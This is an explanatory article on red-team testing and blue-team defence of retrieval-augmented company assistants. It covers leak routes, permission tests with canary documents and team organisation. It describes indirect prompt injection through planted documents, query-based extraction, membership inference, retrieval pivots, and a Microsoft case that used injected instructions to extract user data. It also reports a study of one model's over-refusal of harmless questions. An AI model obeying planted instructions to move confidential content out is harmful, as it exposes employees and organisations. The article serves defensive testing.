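# Red-team testing and blue-team defence of retrieval-augmented AI assistants

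## How a retrieval-augmented assistant works and where it can leak

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a language model that receives passages from a document store before it answers. Organisations build these assistants because a language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which does not include last month's travel policy or the contracts in the legal department's files. Retrieval supplies the missing text when someone asks a question, so the model does not need retraining. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

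An assistant that can search an organisation's documents can also reveal their contents to the wrong person. A red team of people or programs looks for flaws by attacking the system with permission. A blue team builds, runs and monitors the system's controls, which are standing defences that prevent, limit or detect leaks. Both teams need to know how text gets from a stored file to somebody's screen.

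An invented company with 2,000 employees has an assistant that searches an index of 20,000 chunks. A chunk is a passage of a document that the system stores and retrieves as one unit, and the index is the searchable store of all the chunks. The company keeps the chunks in three collections: general (the staff handbook, travel rules, IT guides), HR (personnel letters, grievances, pay reviews) and legal (contracts, disputes, planned deals). The assistant draws on five chunks for each answer. Ordinary staff may read only the general collection.

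### One question through the pipeline

A warehouse employee at the invented company asks the assistant how many weeks of parental leave the company offers. Much of the work behind the answer happened earlier, when the company built the index. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the whole process into six stages: the original sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, context assembly, generation, and delivery of the response.

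A retrieval-augmented assistant relies first on software that gathers files from shared drives, mailboxes and intranet pages. Leaks can originate at this stage, before any model runs. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, that people put names, phone numbers or details of legal cases into documents without realising that the files will later enter an index. Gathering also copies the files, and the copies do not automatically keep the access rules of the originals. Microsoft 365, for example, uses sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to govern how people and programs may handle content. A label on a site or a team does not pass to the items inside it, as Microsoft warns in its guidance on Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant.

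The software then cuts each document into chunks. Microsoft bases a cost estimate for its Azure search service on chunks of 500 tokens, or one to two paragraphs of a PDF. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At that chunk size, the invented company's index holds about 10 million tokens, and the five chunks behind an answer total 2,500. Cutting also separates a passage from its surroundings, so a confidentiality notice on page one of a memo is missing from the chunk that holds page nine.

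Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A common measure of similarity between the list for a question, *q*, and the list for a chunk, *c*, is the cosine of the angle between them, (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖). It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and is near 0 when they have little in common. A question about parental leave can therefore match a passage about time off after the birth of a child, even if they share almost no words.

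Storing text as embeddings does not reliably conceal it. The index usually keeps the original words as well; Microsoft's *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) in Azure AI Search* lists unaltered text among the index's contents, beside the embeddings. A trained decoder can also turn embeddings back into text. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences, cites an experiment in which such a decoder's output scored 83 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the original; encrypting the embeddings cut the score to 12. In another experiment, however, an off-the-shelf decoder recovered almost nothing from clinical notes because it could not handle the medical vocabulary. Embeddings that an administrator has marked as deleted can remain in the index, still open to decoding, until someone rebuilds it.

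When the warehouse employee types the question, the system computes an embedding for it and finds the stored chunks whose embeddings are nearest. A reranker, usually a slower and more exact model, scores these candidates again, and the best five go forward. The scores measure only relevance, so a letter in the HR collection about a named colleague's disputed parental leave may well outrank the handbook. The permission filter should block the letter by keeping chunks the user is not allowed to read out of the search results.

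Newer systems search more than once per question. In Microsoft's "agentic retrieval", a language model reads the question and the earlier conversation and splits the request into smaller queries. The service runs these at the same time, by keyword and by embedding, then reranks each set of results and merges the best. It returns them with references to the sources and a record of the searches. Microsoft's cost estimate assumes three queries per question and up to 50 reranked chunks per query. A permission filter has to cover each of these searches, including queries the employee never wrote.

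After retrieval, application code assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it answers. The context contains the developer's system instructions, the user's question, the retrieved chunks and often earlier turns of the conversation. The model generates its answer from this text one token at a time.

The last stage, display, can leak data because many applications turn parts of an answer into working links and images. When a browser loads an image, it contacts the address given in the answer, and that address can contain data. An outbound channel is any route by which an answer can carry data out of the organisation. Bodea and colleagues note that logs, conversation histories and caches may also keep both questions and answers, where other people can come across them or a later query can bring them up. At the invented company, for example, a support technician who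 reads the logs may see an answer that an HR manager was entitled to see but the technician was not.

### Why the model cannot enforce the rules

When the model runs, the five chunks are plain text in one long sequence of tokens. Each file's access list is still in the document store, and the employee's login is still in the application. A developer can add both to the context, with a line that identifies the employee and a line above each chunk that lists who may read it. But these lines are also just text. They make some answers more likely and others less likely, and no separate code compares the employee with the access list and refuses if they don't match.

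*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2026 review of threats and defences, also holds that traditional permission rules can hardly constrain what a model writes once it has the context. According to *Permit* (2026), developers often place access control outside the model, where software filters the documents before generation or redacts sensitive fields afterwards.

There is some evidence, however, that a stated permission affects a model's internal state. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, when the same question came with different permission scopes. The activations fell into clearly separate clusters, and the researchers used this separation to steer answers back within the user's scope. The surrounding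 system still has to supply the right permission for the current user, and the work began from the observation that models working over knowledge bases can answer beyond a user's permission.

The model is also poorly placed to separate information from instructions. In a conventional database, a programmer can use parameterised queries to guarantee that the engine never executes a stored value as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent because they only predict the next token from the text so far. In one of the post's examples, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV instructing a recruiter's CV-scoring tool to approve the application, and the model may act on it as though the recruiter had written it.

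David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that somebody with fewer privileges manipulates into using them on their behalf. The assistant fits this description because it can search documents that the attacker cannot open. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also attributes the flaw to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and likens it to SQL injection, the classic attack on databases. David C considers that comparison dangerous because SQL injection has a complete remedy and prompt injection may never have one.

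Developers label the parts of a context with special markers that show where the user's words end and a tool's output begins, but these markers seem to have less effect than one would hope. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tested this by wrapping entire conversations in markers for tool output and measuring, inside several models, how strongly the text still registered as the assistant's own words. For text in the assistant's style, the figure stayed between 85 and 98%, when ideally it would have been zero. Writing style, much more than the label, determined the role that the models assigned to a passage. A chunk written like an instruction is therefore a hazard in any of the invented company's three collections, however carefully the application marks it as a document.

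### What counts as a leak

Bodea and colleagues found that many papers discuss data leakage but few specify which form of it they aim to prevent. This omission is serious for an organisation that wants to test its assistant, because a tester cannot score an answer without a rule. The disclosure policy provides that rule by setting out who may receive which content and in what form. A leak is the release of stored content to a person or destination that the policy does not allow.

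Permission to read is only part of such a policy. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as content that an assistant may use to support an answer but must not disclose beyond the policy's limits. Suppose the invented company's general collection includes a commercial publisher's safety manual, under a licence that forbids reproduction. Any employee may ask which gloves to wear with a given solvent, and the assistant may use the manual to answer, but reproducing the page would be a leak. Microsoft 365 Copilot also distinguishes between viewing and copying. According to Microsoft, if a user has the right to view a protected file but not to copy text from it, Copilot will not summarise the file and can only offer a link.

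A fault in Copilot in early 2026 shows that whether something counts as a leak can depend on the definition used. Some customers had set a policy that barred the assistant from processing email with a Confidential label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a coding error let the chat function pick up such messages anyway if they were in the Sent Items or Drafts folders. In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, a Microsoft spokesperson stressed that the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. That may well be right, and nothing leaked if the test is access rights, but the content did leak under the disclosure policy because it went into an assistant from which the customer had expressly excluded it.

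The policy also has to specify whether it protects wording or facts. Liu and colleagues tested a guard that blocks any run of eight tokens matching the source. It reduced the copying of 20-token passages to 0.0%, but an attacker using three adaptive queries still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system running Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Such a guard might be enough for the publisher's safety manual. It would do little to protect a pay review, where the sensitive part is a single number that the assistant can state in different words.

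### Four leak routes

Content can reach the wrong person or place in four main ways, two of which don't involve a breach of the permission filter.

- Wrong permissions. Someone asks an ordinary question and the search returns a chunk that this person may not read, because the filter is missing, works from an outdated list or checks the wrong people. Microsoft's Channel Agent, which answers questions inside a Teams channel, checks the rights of the person who asks but not those of everyone else in the channel, so Microsoft warns that it could summarise items that some members have no permission to open. No attacker is necessary. At the invented company, one HR folder filed in the general collection by mistake would do it.

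- Extraction by repeated questions. An extraction attack is a series of questions designed to copy out as much of the index as possible. With five chunks per answer, a full copy of the invented company's 20,000 chunks takes at least 4,000 answers, and more in practice because searches keep returning some of the same chunks. The whole staff would generate that many by asking two questions each. An employee may read the general collection anyway, so copying it is a leak only if the policy forbids bulk copying or the text leaves the company. A thief with an employee's password has no such excuse, and a broken filter would open the HR and legal collections to the same method.

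- Instructions hidden in documents. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in a document or email, which the assistant later retrieves and obeys. NIST points out that the attack depends on the ability to modify material that will enter the context; the attacker needs no account on the assistant. An outsider could email a contract draft to the invented company's lawyers. When a lawyer's question brings up that draft, the assistant is working with the lawyer's rights, so the permission filter correctly lets legal chunks through, and the hidden text can direct the model to pack their contents into an outbound channel.

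- Inference that a document exists. Sometimes the secret is that there is a file at all, for instance one in the legal collection about closing a site. An attacker can ask questions whose answers depend on whether the document is in the index, a technique that researchers call membership inference. A clumsy refusal gives the same thing away. Office365ITPros sent an email with a Confidential label about a fictitious "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot withheld the content but replied that it had found an internal reference. The person asking had written the email, so no harm came of it, but the same reply to a warehouse employee asking about a site closure would confirm the rumour.

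## What a red-team test shows and what a standing defence must do

An organisation with a retrieval-augmented assistant has to find the routes through which the assistant can leak information, and keep them closed for as long as it runs. A red team usually does the first job and a blue team the second. Both names are much older than AI and have shifted in meaning, so two suppliers who offer "red teaming" may be selling different services.

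### From war games to AI

The colours in "red team" and "blue team" go back to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there to the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems.

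NIST's glossary describes a *red team* as a group authorised to imitate a potential adversary's attack on an organisation. The group aims to improve security by demonstrating both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A red team should therefore report the controls that stopped it as well as those that failed.

NIST defines *blue team* in two ways. The first is a group that defends an organisation's systems against real or mock attackers over a significant period. The second is a group of independent reviewers who examine a network and recommend improvements, often before a red team arrives. An assistant in daily use needs the long-term defenders, and a contract for "blue team services" should specify which kind it means. A white team referees an exercise, though NIST also uses the term for the few people who know in advance about an unannounced test.

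*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025) governs attack tests at large banks, insurers and other financial firms. It defines purple teaming as collaborative testing that involves both the testers and the blue team, and a blue team as defenders who do not know that the test is happening.

The terms lost much of this when they were applied to AI. Majumdar and colleagues' working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Such a test involves no surprise and doesn't require a defender to notice anything. Majumdar and colleagues also complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the system around it. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed industry cases and the research literature in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, and concluded that treating the practice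 as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater".

Testing the model alone is close to useless for finding wrong permissions. If the search retrieves a chunk that the user is not allowed to read and the model summarises it accurately, the model passes the test even though the summary leaks company data.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's red team tests whole products as well as models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and October 2024. The paper advises testers to start from a harm that would matter in the application and work backwards to the ways it could happen. At the invented company, that harm might be a warehouse employee reading a colleague's grievance letter, so a tester would check folders and labels well before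 trying more sophisticated attacks.

Simple methods often worked as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and sometimes better. Optimised attacks typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. The most effective attacks often combined weaknesses in several parts of a system. In one operation, the team used injected instructions to discover a product's internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data. Another operation exploited an outdated video-processing component, a flaw that would have existed without any AI.

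Bullwinkel and colleagues consider retrieval-augmented assistants often susceptible to indirect prompt injection, and report using it in various operations to extract private data. They advise developers to assume that a model will output any private information it receives alongside untrusted text. They also note that benchmarks measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Automation helps, they say, because a prompt that fails once may succeed later, so testers need many attempts, but people still have to choose the targets and judge specialised content. They find offensive or biased output hard to measure because people disagree about what counts as harm. This difficulty matters less for leaks if the organisation has a clear disclosure policy.

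This is a company's account of its own work. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how many operations found a serious flaw or how long the repairs took, and none of their five case studies concerns an assistant that searches a company's files. Their lessons deserve considerable weight because they come from long experience, but they are not measured results.

### Two jobs compared

At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. Testing and standing defence differ in much more than who writes the fixes.

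| | Red-team test | Blue-team defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question asked | Can someone obtain content that the disclosure policy denies them? | Is anyone obtaining it now, and can everyone else still do their work? |
| Duration | Days to months, with an end date | As long as the assistant runs |
| Access | What the imagined attacker would have, sometimes with extra help | Settings, logs, permission lists and the index |
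| Product | A dated report of what worked and what failed | Working controls, alerts and a record of incidents |
| Measure of success | Important flaws found, and a clear account of what the testers tried | Few leaks, quick detection and few wrongful refusals |
| Cost of error | False reassurance, or harm to live data during the test | Content in the wrong hands, or staff cut off from documents they need |

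A red team needs only one success to prove that a leak is possible, but a blue team has to stop every route. Suppose an attacker tries all four leak routes, and the controls on each have an independent 95% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

The blue team also has to keep the assistant useful to ordinary users. If the invented company's staff ask 4,000 questions a day and a check on the answers wrongly blocks 1% of them, 40 legitimate requests fail each day. Switching the assistant off would prevent all of its leaks, but it would not be a successful defence because staff could no longer use the assistant.

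Bullwinkel and colleagues propose making an attack take more effort and resources than it is worth to the attacker, which is a more realistic goal than perfection. This makes the blue team's task less hopeless against deliberate attackers. It doesn't help when an employee can reach a confidential file by asking an innocent question, because that takes no special effort.

### One lost label, seen from both sides

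An HR officer at the invented company moves a file on grievance settlements to a new folder, and its copy in the index loses the label that restricts it to HR. The permission filter treats unlabelled chunks as general, so all 2,000 employees can now retrieve the file, which makes up only 12 of the index's 20,000 chunks.

A red-team tester, using the account of an ordinary warehouse employee, asks the assistant in plain words how the company has settled recent grievances. The assistant returns names, sums and a reference to the file. The tester repeats the question from a second ordinary account, in case the first had special access, and then stops, because copying the rest would expose more personal data without proving anything more.

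The tester's report gives the date, both accounts and their rights, the question, the answer, the file and the rule in the disclosure policy that the answer broke. The tester can't see the filter's settings, so can only guess at the cause, and marks it as a guess. The report also lists 60 other questions about HR and legal matters that produced nothing restricted, so that the blue team can tell which controls worked and which were never tested. The European Commission likewise requires testers at financial firms to report unsuccessful attack paths alongside successful ones.

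The same event looks normal on the blue team's screens. An employee asked a question, the filter passed all five chunks it checked, and the assistant answered. No alert appears because the filter applied its rule correctly to a chunk with the wrong status.

Once the report arrives, the blue team can answer questions that the red team could not. It removes the file from the index and searches the logs for earlier answers that drew on the 12 chunks. It finds that three employees received parts of the file over the previous six weeks. The team records the period of exposure, the people who saw the content, the relevant log entries, the confirmed cause and the fact that no alert went off at any step.

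The blue team then counts the other chunks without a label and finds 3,000, nearly all of them harmless. Blocking every unlabelled chunk would close the route within minutes, but it would also make 15% of the index unavailable to everyone, perhaps including the travel rules and the page on parental leave. The blue team has to weigh that loss against the risk that another confidential file is among the 3,000. For a lasting repair, it also has to find out why labels disappear.

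### What a clean report establishes

If the red team had tested a week before the label disappeared, it might have found nothing. Its report would have been correct, but of no use for assessing the file a week later.

If a red-team test finds no leaks, its report shows that particular testers, using particular accounts and methods, failed to obtain particular content between two dates. This is useful, especially if the report lists the attempts so that readers can judge how hard the testers tried. The result does not cover untested routes or documents added later, and it may no longer hold if the model or search settings change. Statistics are needed to judge how far a series of failed attempts rules out a rare leak.

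The attestation that EU authorities issue after testing a financial firm is suitably modest, because its required contents include no assurance that the firm is secure. It must give the dates, the business functions in scope, any of those functions that the test left out, whether the testers were the firm's own staff, the days of active testing and the documents that the authority examined.

Majumdar and colleagues therefore want monitoring to continue after the test, since testing before launch cannot anticipate every problem. Monitoring alone is not enough either, because a lack of alerts may mean that nobody is attacking or that the alarms don't work.

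In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), tested a large federal civilian organisation in an exercise called SILENTSHIELD. Its red team began by imitating a sophisticated state attacker. According to CISA, after reaching its first objectives, the team switched to a wider and often cruder set of tools to get the defenders' attention, and it left the system logs intact. SecurityWeek reported that five months in, the agency told the organisation's security centre about the intrusion and learned that the defenders had not identified it. The organisation collected its logs poorly and relied on recognising known attacks.

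The case involved one organisation's network, so it cannot be used to estimate how often monitoring of AI assistants fails. It does show that defenders can watch a system for months and miss people who are trying to be noticed. The lost label would be even harder to spot from activity alone, because the logs contain no related event until somebody asks about grievances. A tester can ask about them before anyone else does.

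### Separate or joint teams

People who run these tests have long disagreed about how closely the two teams should work together. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a review for the US Secretary of Defense, attributes much of the difficulty to a trade-off between independence and interaction. Some red teams fail because the bureaucracy "captures" them, or because they try to guess what their sponsor wants to hear. Others have so little contact with the people they challenge that they become critics on the sidelines.

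The review's best case for independence is a US Navy programme that had searched since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might threaten American missile submarines. Its red team had detailed access to the submarine programme but answered to a senior official outside that programme's management. The Board counted this arrangement, along with stable funding and capable staff, among the reasons the work lasted.

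The need for surprise is another reason to keep the teams apart. The European Commission wants tests at financial firms to be covert because security staff who know about a test are likely to be more alert than usual, which would change the result.

But even an independent red team's findings improve nothing unless they reach someone who can act on them. The Board found that some missile-defence red teams had hardly any contact with the programme's designers, and that their findings tended to have little effect on the programme. In one long-running project, young officers and officials built countermeasures without access to classified information. Several of the devices worked in flight tests, but the Board could not tell whether the programme had changed much as a result.

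Joint work also shortens the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a fix can introduce new risks, and suggest that continuous purple teaming may therefore make a system harder to attack than a single round of red teaming would. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair on its Phi-3 language models. The suggestion is plausible, but they do not directly compare the two approaches.

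When red and blue teams work closely together, they can end up defending only against the attack they have just seen. *Unlocking Data with Generative AI and RAG* (Bourne, 2024), a textbook, has the reader play a red team that tries to uncover an assistant's system instructions, then a blue team that adds a second model to check the answers. Bourne warns that this is only one possible solution. The exercises are a good way to learn how an attack shapes a control, but a reader could complete both and still leave a grievance file open to every employee.

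Large exercises often settle the dispute by attacking covertly first and then working with the defenders. CISA spent about five months on its covert attack and three helping the defenders improve how they detect, respond to and hunt for threats. The European Commission requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, after which the firm tells its blue team about the test. Within 10 weeks of the end of active testing, both sides must write their reports and replay the attack together, and the firm must hold a purple-team exercise on the weaknesses found and on anything the testers could not try.

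Whether to tell the blue team about a test of an assistant depends on which control is being tested. A permission filter is software and gives the same result whether or not the team knows, provided nobody changes its settings for the test, so secrecy adds little. Secrecy matters when testing whether people will notice an attack and respond well.

Keeping a test secret can also prolong a real exposure. If the red team found the grievance file on the first day of a 12-week covert test and told no one, 2,000 people could keep reading it until the test ended. The EU rules allow the person in charge to suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that put data at risk. An exposed HR file seems reason enough to tell the blue team immediately, even if the test is then no longer covert.

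The invented company's red and blue teams could therefore spend a few days testing its permission filter together, with the blue team following each question in the logs. Later, a tester could spend a week asking several hundred questions from an ordinary account to find out whether anyone notices. Only the head of security and one senior manager would know about this second test.

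## Planning the exercise and testing permissions first

A broken permission filter makes the results of every other test unreliable. If a long series of questions retrieves an HR letter, the tester can't tell whether the series was necessary or whether anyone could have got the letter by asking once. The invented company therefore tests permissions before it tries to copy out the index or plant hostile documents. Asking the permission test's questions takes an afternoon. The planning takes longer, and a careless plan can make a test that finds no leaks worthless.

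### Decisions before the first question

Testers need written permission before they start. A tester who uses a warehouse account to ask about colleagues' grievances looks the same as an employee who is snooping, and in many countries unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime. The head of security can approve an attack on the assistant, but HR and the legal department are responsible for the documents it might expose, so at the invented company all three sign. Their letter lists the testers, accounts, dates, systems and permitted methods, and names someone the testers can phone at any hour. If a supplier hosts the model or the index, its terms may also restrict testing.

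The same letter sets the stopping rules. When a line of questioning produces a real confidential document, the testers confirm it once from a second account, stop, and phone the contact the same day. They halt the whole exercise if the assistant slows down for ordinary staff or the logs show signs of a real intruder. Written rules help because a tester who has just found something will want to see how much more there is.

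The testers then list whether each account should be allowed or denied access to each document. These expected results have to come from the disclosure policy, not the access lists. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) explains that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but many employees can view far more than anyone intended, through company-wide sites, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. A test based on the access lists would treat all of that unintended access as correct. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that agents had revealed information to the wrong employees in many cases. He gave no count, and Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks in a Copilot rollout.

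Next, the plan has to say whom the testers are imitating.

| Attacker | Starts with | A leak would be | How a tester imitates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious employee | An ordinary account and plenty of time | Any HR or legal content | Plain questions from an account with the same rights |
| Outside customer | A public chat page, if the company has one | Anything not meant for the public | Questions from outside, with no staff login |
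| Sender of an email | No account, only a way to get text into the index | Company content reaching an address the sender controls | Harmless marked messages from an outside address |
| Thief using a compromised account | Everything the account's owner may read | Any company content in the thief's hands | A test account with the owner's role, used heavily |

These attacker types can overlap. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) assumes an attacker who has an ordinary account in one department and can also add 10 to 20 chunks to the shared index through wiki edits or support tickets. Many real employees have this access. The permission test needs only curious employees, in three different jobs.

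How much access the testers get is a separate choice. According to *LeakDojo* (2026), research on these leaks usually assumes that the attacker can send questions and read final answers for a limited number of rounds, without knowing how the system is built. Testers call this black-box access. It is realistic, but a black-box tester can't see which chunks the search fetched, so the invented company's testers ask questions as an attacker would and score the results with the blue team's logs.

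A query budget is the number of questions the testers may ask. It should match the number the imagined attacker could ask without being caught, because the result depends heavily on the budget. The attack in *Connect the Dots* (2026) reached up to 84.4% coverage of a document collection within 1,000 queries, and a test that stopped after 50 would have made the same system look much safer. Testing for permission faults takes fewer questions per document. The invented company budgets 600 questions in total.

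The company also has to choose between testing on the live system and testing on a copy. A copy is the right place to test hostile documents, because staff can keep working undisturbed. It is less suitable for testing permissions, because it is usually built with new accounts and well-organised folders, while permission faults come from years of disorder in the real ones. A full copy also gives the company a second store of confidential text to protect. The invented company rehearses its script on a small copy, then runs the permission test on the live assistant.

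When the assistant leaks text from a document, the testers record the document's identifier and the shortest excerpt that proves the leak, keep both in an encrypted folder that only named people can open, and delete them on an agreed date. Automated grading causes another leak if the grader is a language model on another company's servers, because every leaked answer sent for grading leaves the organisation.

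### Why the whole application and not the model

A model tested without retrieval has no access to documents such as HR letters, so the test cannot show whether the assistant would reveal them. Retrieval also changes how a model behaves with the knowledge it already has. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) showed this by testing eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. In the retrieval runs, a keyword search picked the five best-matching paragraphs from about 20 million in English Wikipedia. The models were instructed to answer only from those paragraphs or, in a further run, to use their own knowledge as well. A separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was unsafe.

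Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stayed very low. Harmful source material was not the main cause, since only 5.3% of the sets of retrieved documents contained a harmful answer, and 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the documents were safe. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 3.6% of the questions without documents and to 11.4% with safe documents. A single document was enough to change a model's behaviour.

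An and colleagues also tried mathematically optimised attack prompts on two of the models, with 50 questions for each. Most of the prompts that worked on Llama-3-8B without retrieval failed once retrieved documents were added to the question. Optimising the prompts with documents in place helped, but the attack text changed which documents the search returned, and the success rate fell again. So testing only the model can miss failures that occur in the application and find others that don't.

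The study measured harmful answers rather than leaks and tested models from 2023 and 2024, so I wouldn't apply its percentages to a current assistant.

 The design is worth copying, though: ask the same questions with and without the retrieved documents, and any difference comes from the application.

Gemma-7B looked safe in the study because it often refused to answer. It gave few unsafe answers with retrieval, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given. No other model refused more than 4.7%. Similarly, an assistant can pass a permission test only because it failed to find any documents.

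### Canary documents and test accounts

A canary document is a fake document with a unique string, planted so that any appearance of the string reveals a leak. Canaries let testers look for leaks without reading anyone's real grievance, and they settle most disputes about whether an answer came from a restricted file.

At the invented company, the string is a reference number in the same format as the real ones. A model that summarises a letter may leave the number out, so each canary also contains an invented fact, such as a settlement of an odd amount paid to a person who doesn't exist. The fact must be one no model could know or easily guess. When An and colleagues gave models irrelevant documents, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly from its own knowledge.

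The company splits documents into 500-token chunks, so each canary document is shorter than that. A longer document would need the canary string in every chunk.

A canary should resemble the real letters around it, with the department's template, a plausible file name and the usual length. A page of placeholder text might rank too far below the real letters in the search to reach the filter. At companies whose software labels documents by their content, it might also miss the label that a real letter would get.

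Each canary also has to enter the index by the ordinary route, because a tester who writes it straight into the index with perfect labels skips the step where labels get lost. Of the invented company's 20 HR canaries, eight go into folders that pass on their permissions, four move between folders after indexing, four arrive as email attachments and four are scanned PDFs.

The canary documents name only invented people and sites, because an employee might come across one and believe it. A fake memo about closing a real warehouse, for example, could cause panic. HR and legal keep a list of the canaries and remove them after the exercise, unless the blue team wants to leave some in place as alarms.

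Test accounts should be created through the same process as accounts for new staff. An account made by hand may lack membership in the all-staff group that gives people access to overshared files, and a tester's own account may still have extra rights from an earlier job. Each question should start a new conversation so that earlier turns don't enter the context.

### The permission test

The invented company uses three accounts and 40 canaries: 5 in the general collection, 20 in HR and 15 in legal.

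| Account | General (5) | HR (20) | Legal (15) | Forbidden pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse employee | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | 35 |
| HR officer | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | 15 |
| Company lawyer | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | 20 |

Three accounts and 40 documents make 120 pairs. In 70 of them the account is forbidden to read the document, and in the other 50 it is allowed. For each pair, the testers ask about the document in five ways: by title, by topic in everyday words, by the name of the person involved, by the specific fact, and through a broad request that happens to include the subject. This gives 600 questions, 350 of them on forbidden pairs. At ten seconds per question, a script finishes in 100 minutes.

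The testers use the 250 questions on allowed pairs to check that the forbidden trials were a fair test. Suppose that 30 of the HR officer's 100 questions about HR canaries fail to retrieve the right document. The same 30 questions would probably have failed for the warehouse employee and the lawyer even with no filter, so 60 of the 350 forbidden trials did not test the filter. The testers rewrite those questions and run them again.

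Each trial has two checks. The first searches the answer for the canary's string and its invented fact, and the second searches the log for any forbidden chunk that entered the context. A forbidden chunk in the context is a failure even if the answer doesn't reveal it, because the filter has let it through and the model might reveal it when asked a slightly different question, or the same one tomorrow. The log has to record the context as the model received it, since some systems search first and filter afterwards, and their raw search results will contain forbidden chunks even when the filter works correctly.

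The second check also covers real documents without extra work. If the warehouse employee's context contains a real HR letter, the pair fails even though no canary appeared. The testers should compare each chunk's source file with HR's own list of its files, because relying on the label in the index would miss any file whose label was missing or wrong, like the grievance settlements.

Testers should count results by pair rather than by question. Five phrasings of the question for one pair mostly test the same filter decision about the same label, so they are not five independent trials. A pair fails if any phrasing fails. Even if all 70 pairs pass, the filter could still have a rare fault.

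### Usual causes of failure

- Labels lost at ingestion. A move to a new folder cost the grievance file its label, and a change of format or arrival as an attachment can do the same. Bodea and colleagues add that employees may alter metadata or tags by accident, which can also make an important document impossible to find.

- Stale permissions. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can read board papers because somebody added a project group to the library three years ago. The filter works perfectly and the assistant summarises the papers. The opposite fault occurs when the company withdraws a right but the index keeps the old list. To test for it, the invented company moves its HR test account to another department halfway through and measures how long the HR canaries remain available.

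- Shared caches and stores. Some assistants save an answer and reuse it when a similar question arrives. If the cache ignores who is asking, a warehouse employee can receive an answer written for an HR officer. The log of retrieved chunks would show nothing, because no search took place, so only the check on the answer can catch this. Testers should put some questions to the authorised account first and to the forbidden one straight afterwards. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) passes on a related warning from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software risks: a vector database that several groups share can leak between them if its partitions and access controls are inadequate.

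- Citations and titles. When a policy stops Copilot from processing a labelled file, the file can still appear among the answer's citations, according to Microsoft, although Copilot doesn't use its content. For many files this is harmless. A title that names an employee and the word "dismissal" gives away most of what matters, so the testers search citations as well as the text of the answer.

- Differences between applications. Bertram describes a label setting that keeps Copilot away from a file in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook but leaves the content available in Teams and Copilot Chat. The testers need to repeat a sample of questions wherever staff can reach the assistant.

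### Links across a knowledge graph

Some assistants add a second kind of search. A knowledge graph is a network that records which people, suppliers, systems and other named things appear in which documents. The ordinary search finds a few chunks, software picks out the names in them, and the graph supplies other chunks that mention the same names. If the permission filter covers only the ordinary search, an allowed chunk about a supplier can lead through the supplier's name to a forbidden one. Thornton calls this a retrieval pivot and measures it with a simple ratio:

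retrieval pivot risk = questions with at least one forbidden item in the context / all questions asked

The main experiment used 1,000 synthetic documents from four groups sharing one system. The risk was zero with ordinary search and a filter. With the graph added, 334 of 350 ordinary questions (95.4%) brought forbidden items into the context, an average of 16 out of about 110 items. This happened without planted documents or questions worded as attacks. The synthetic documents deliberately shared 40 names across groups, but the risk was still 93% in a separate run without those names. The software had also linked documents through dates, sums of money and generic terms.

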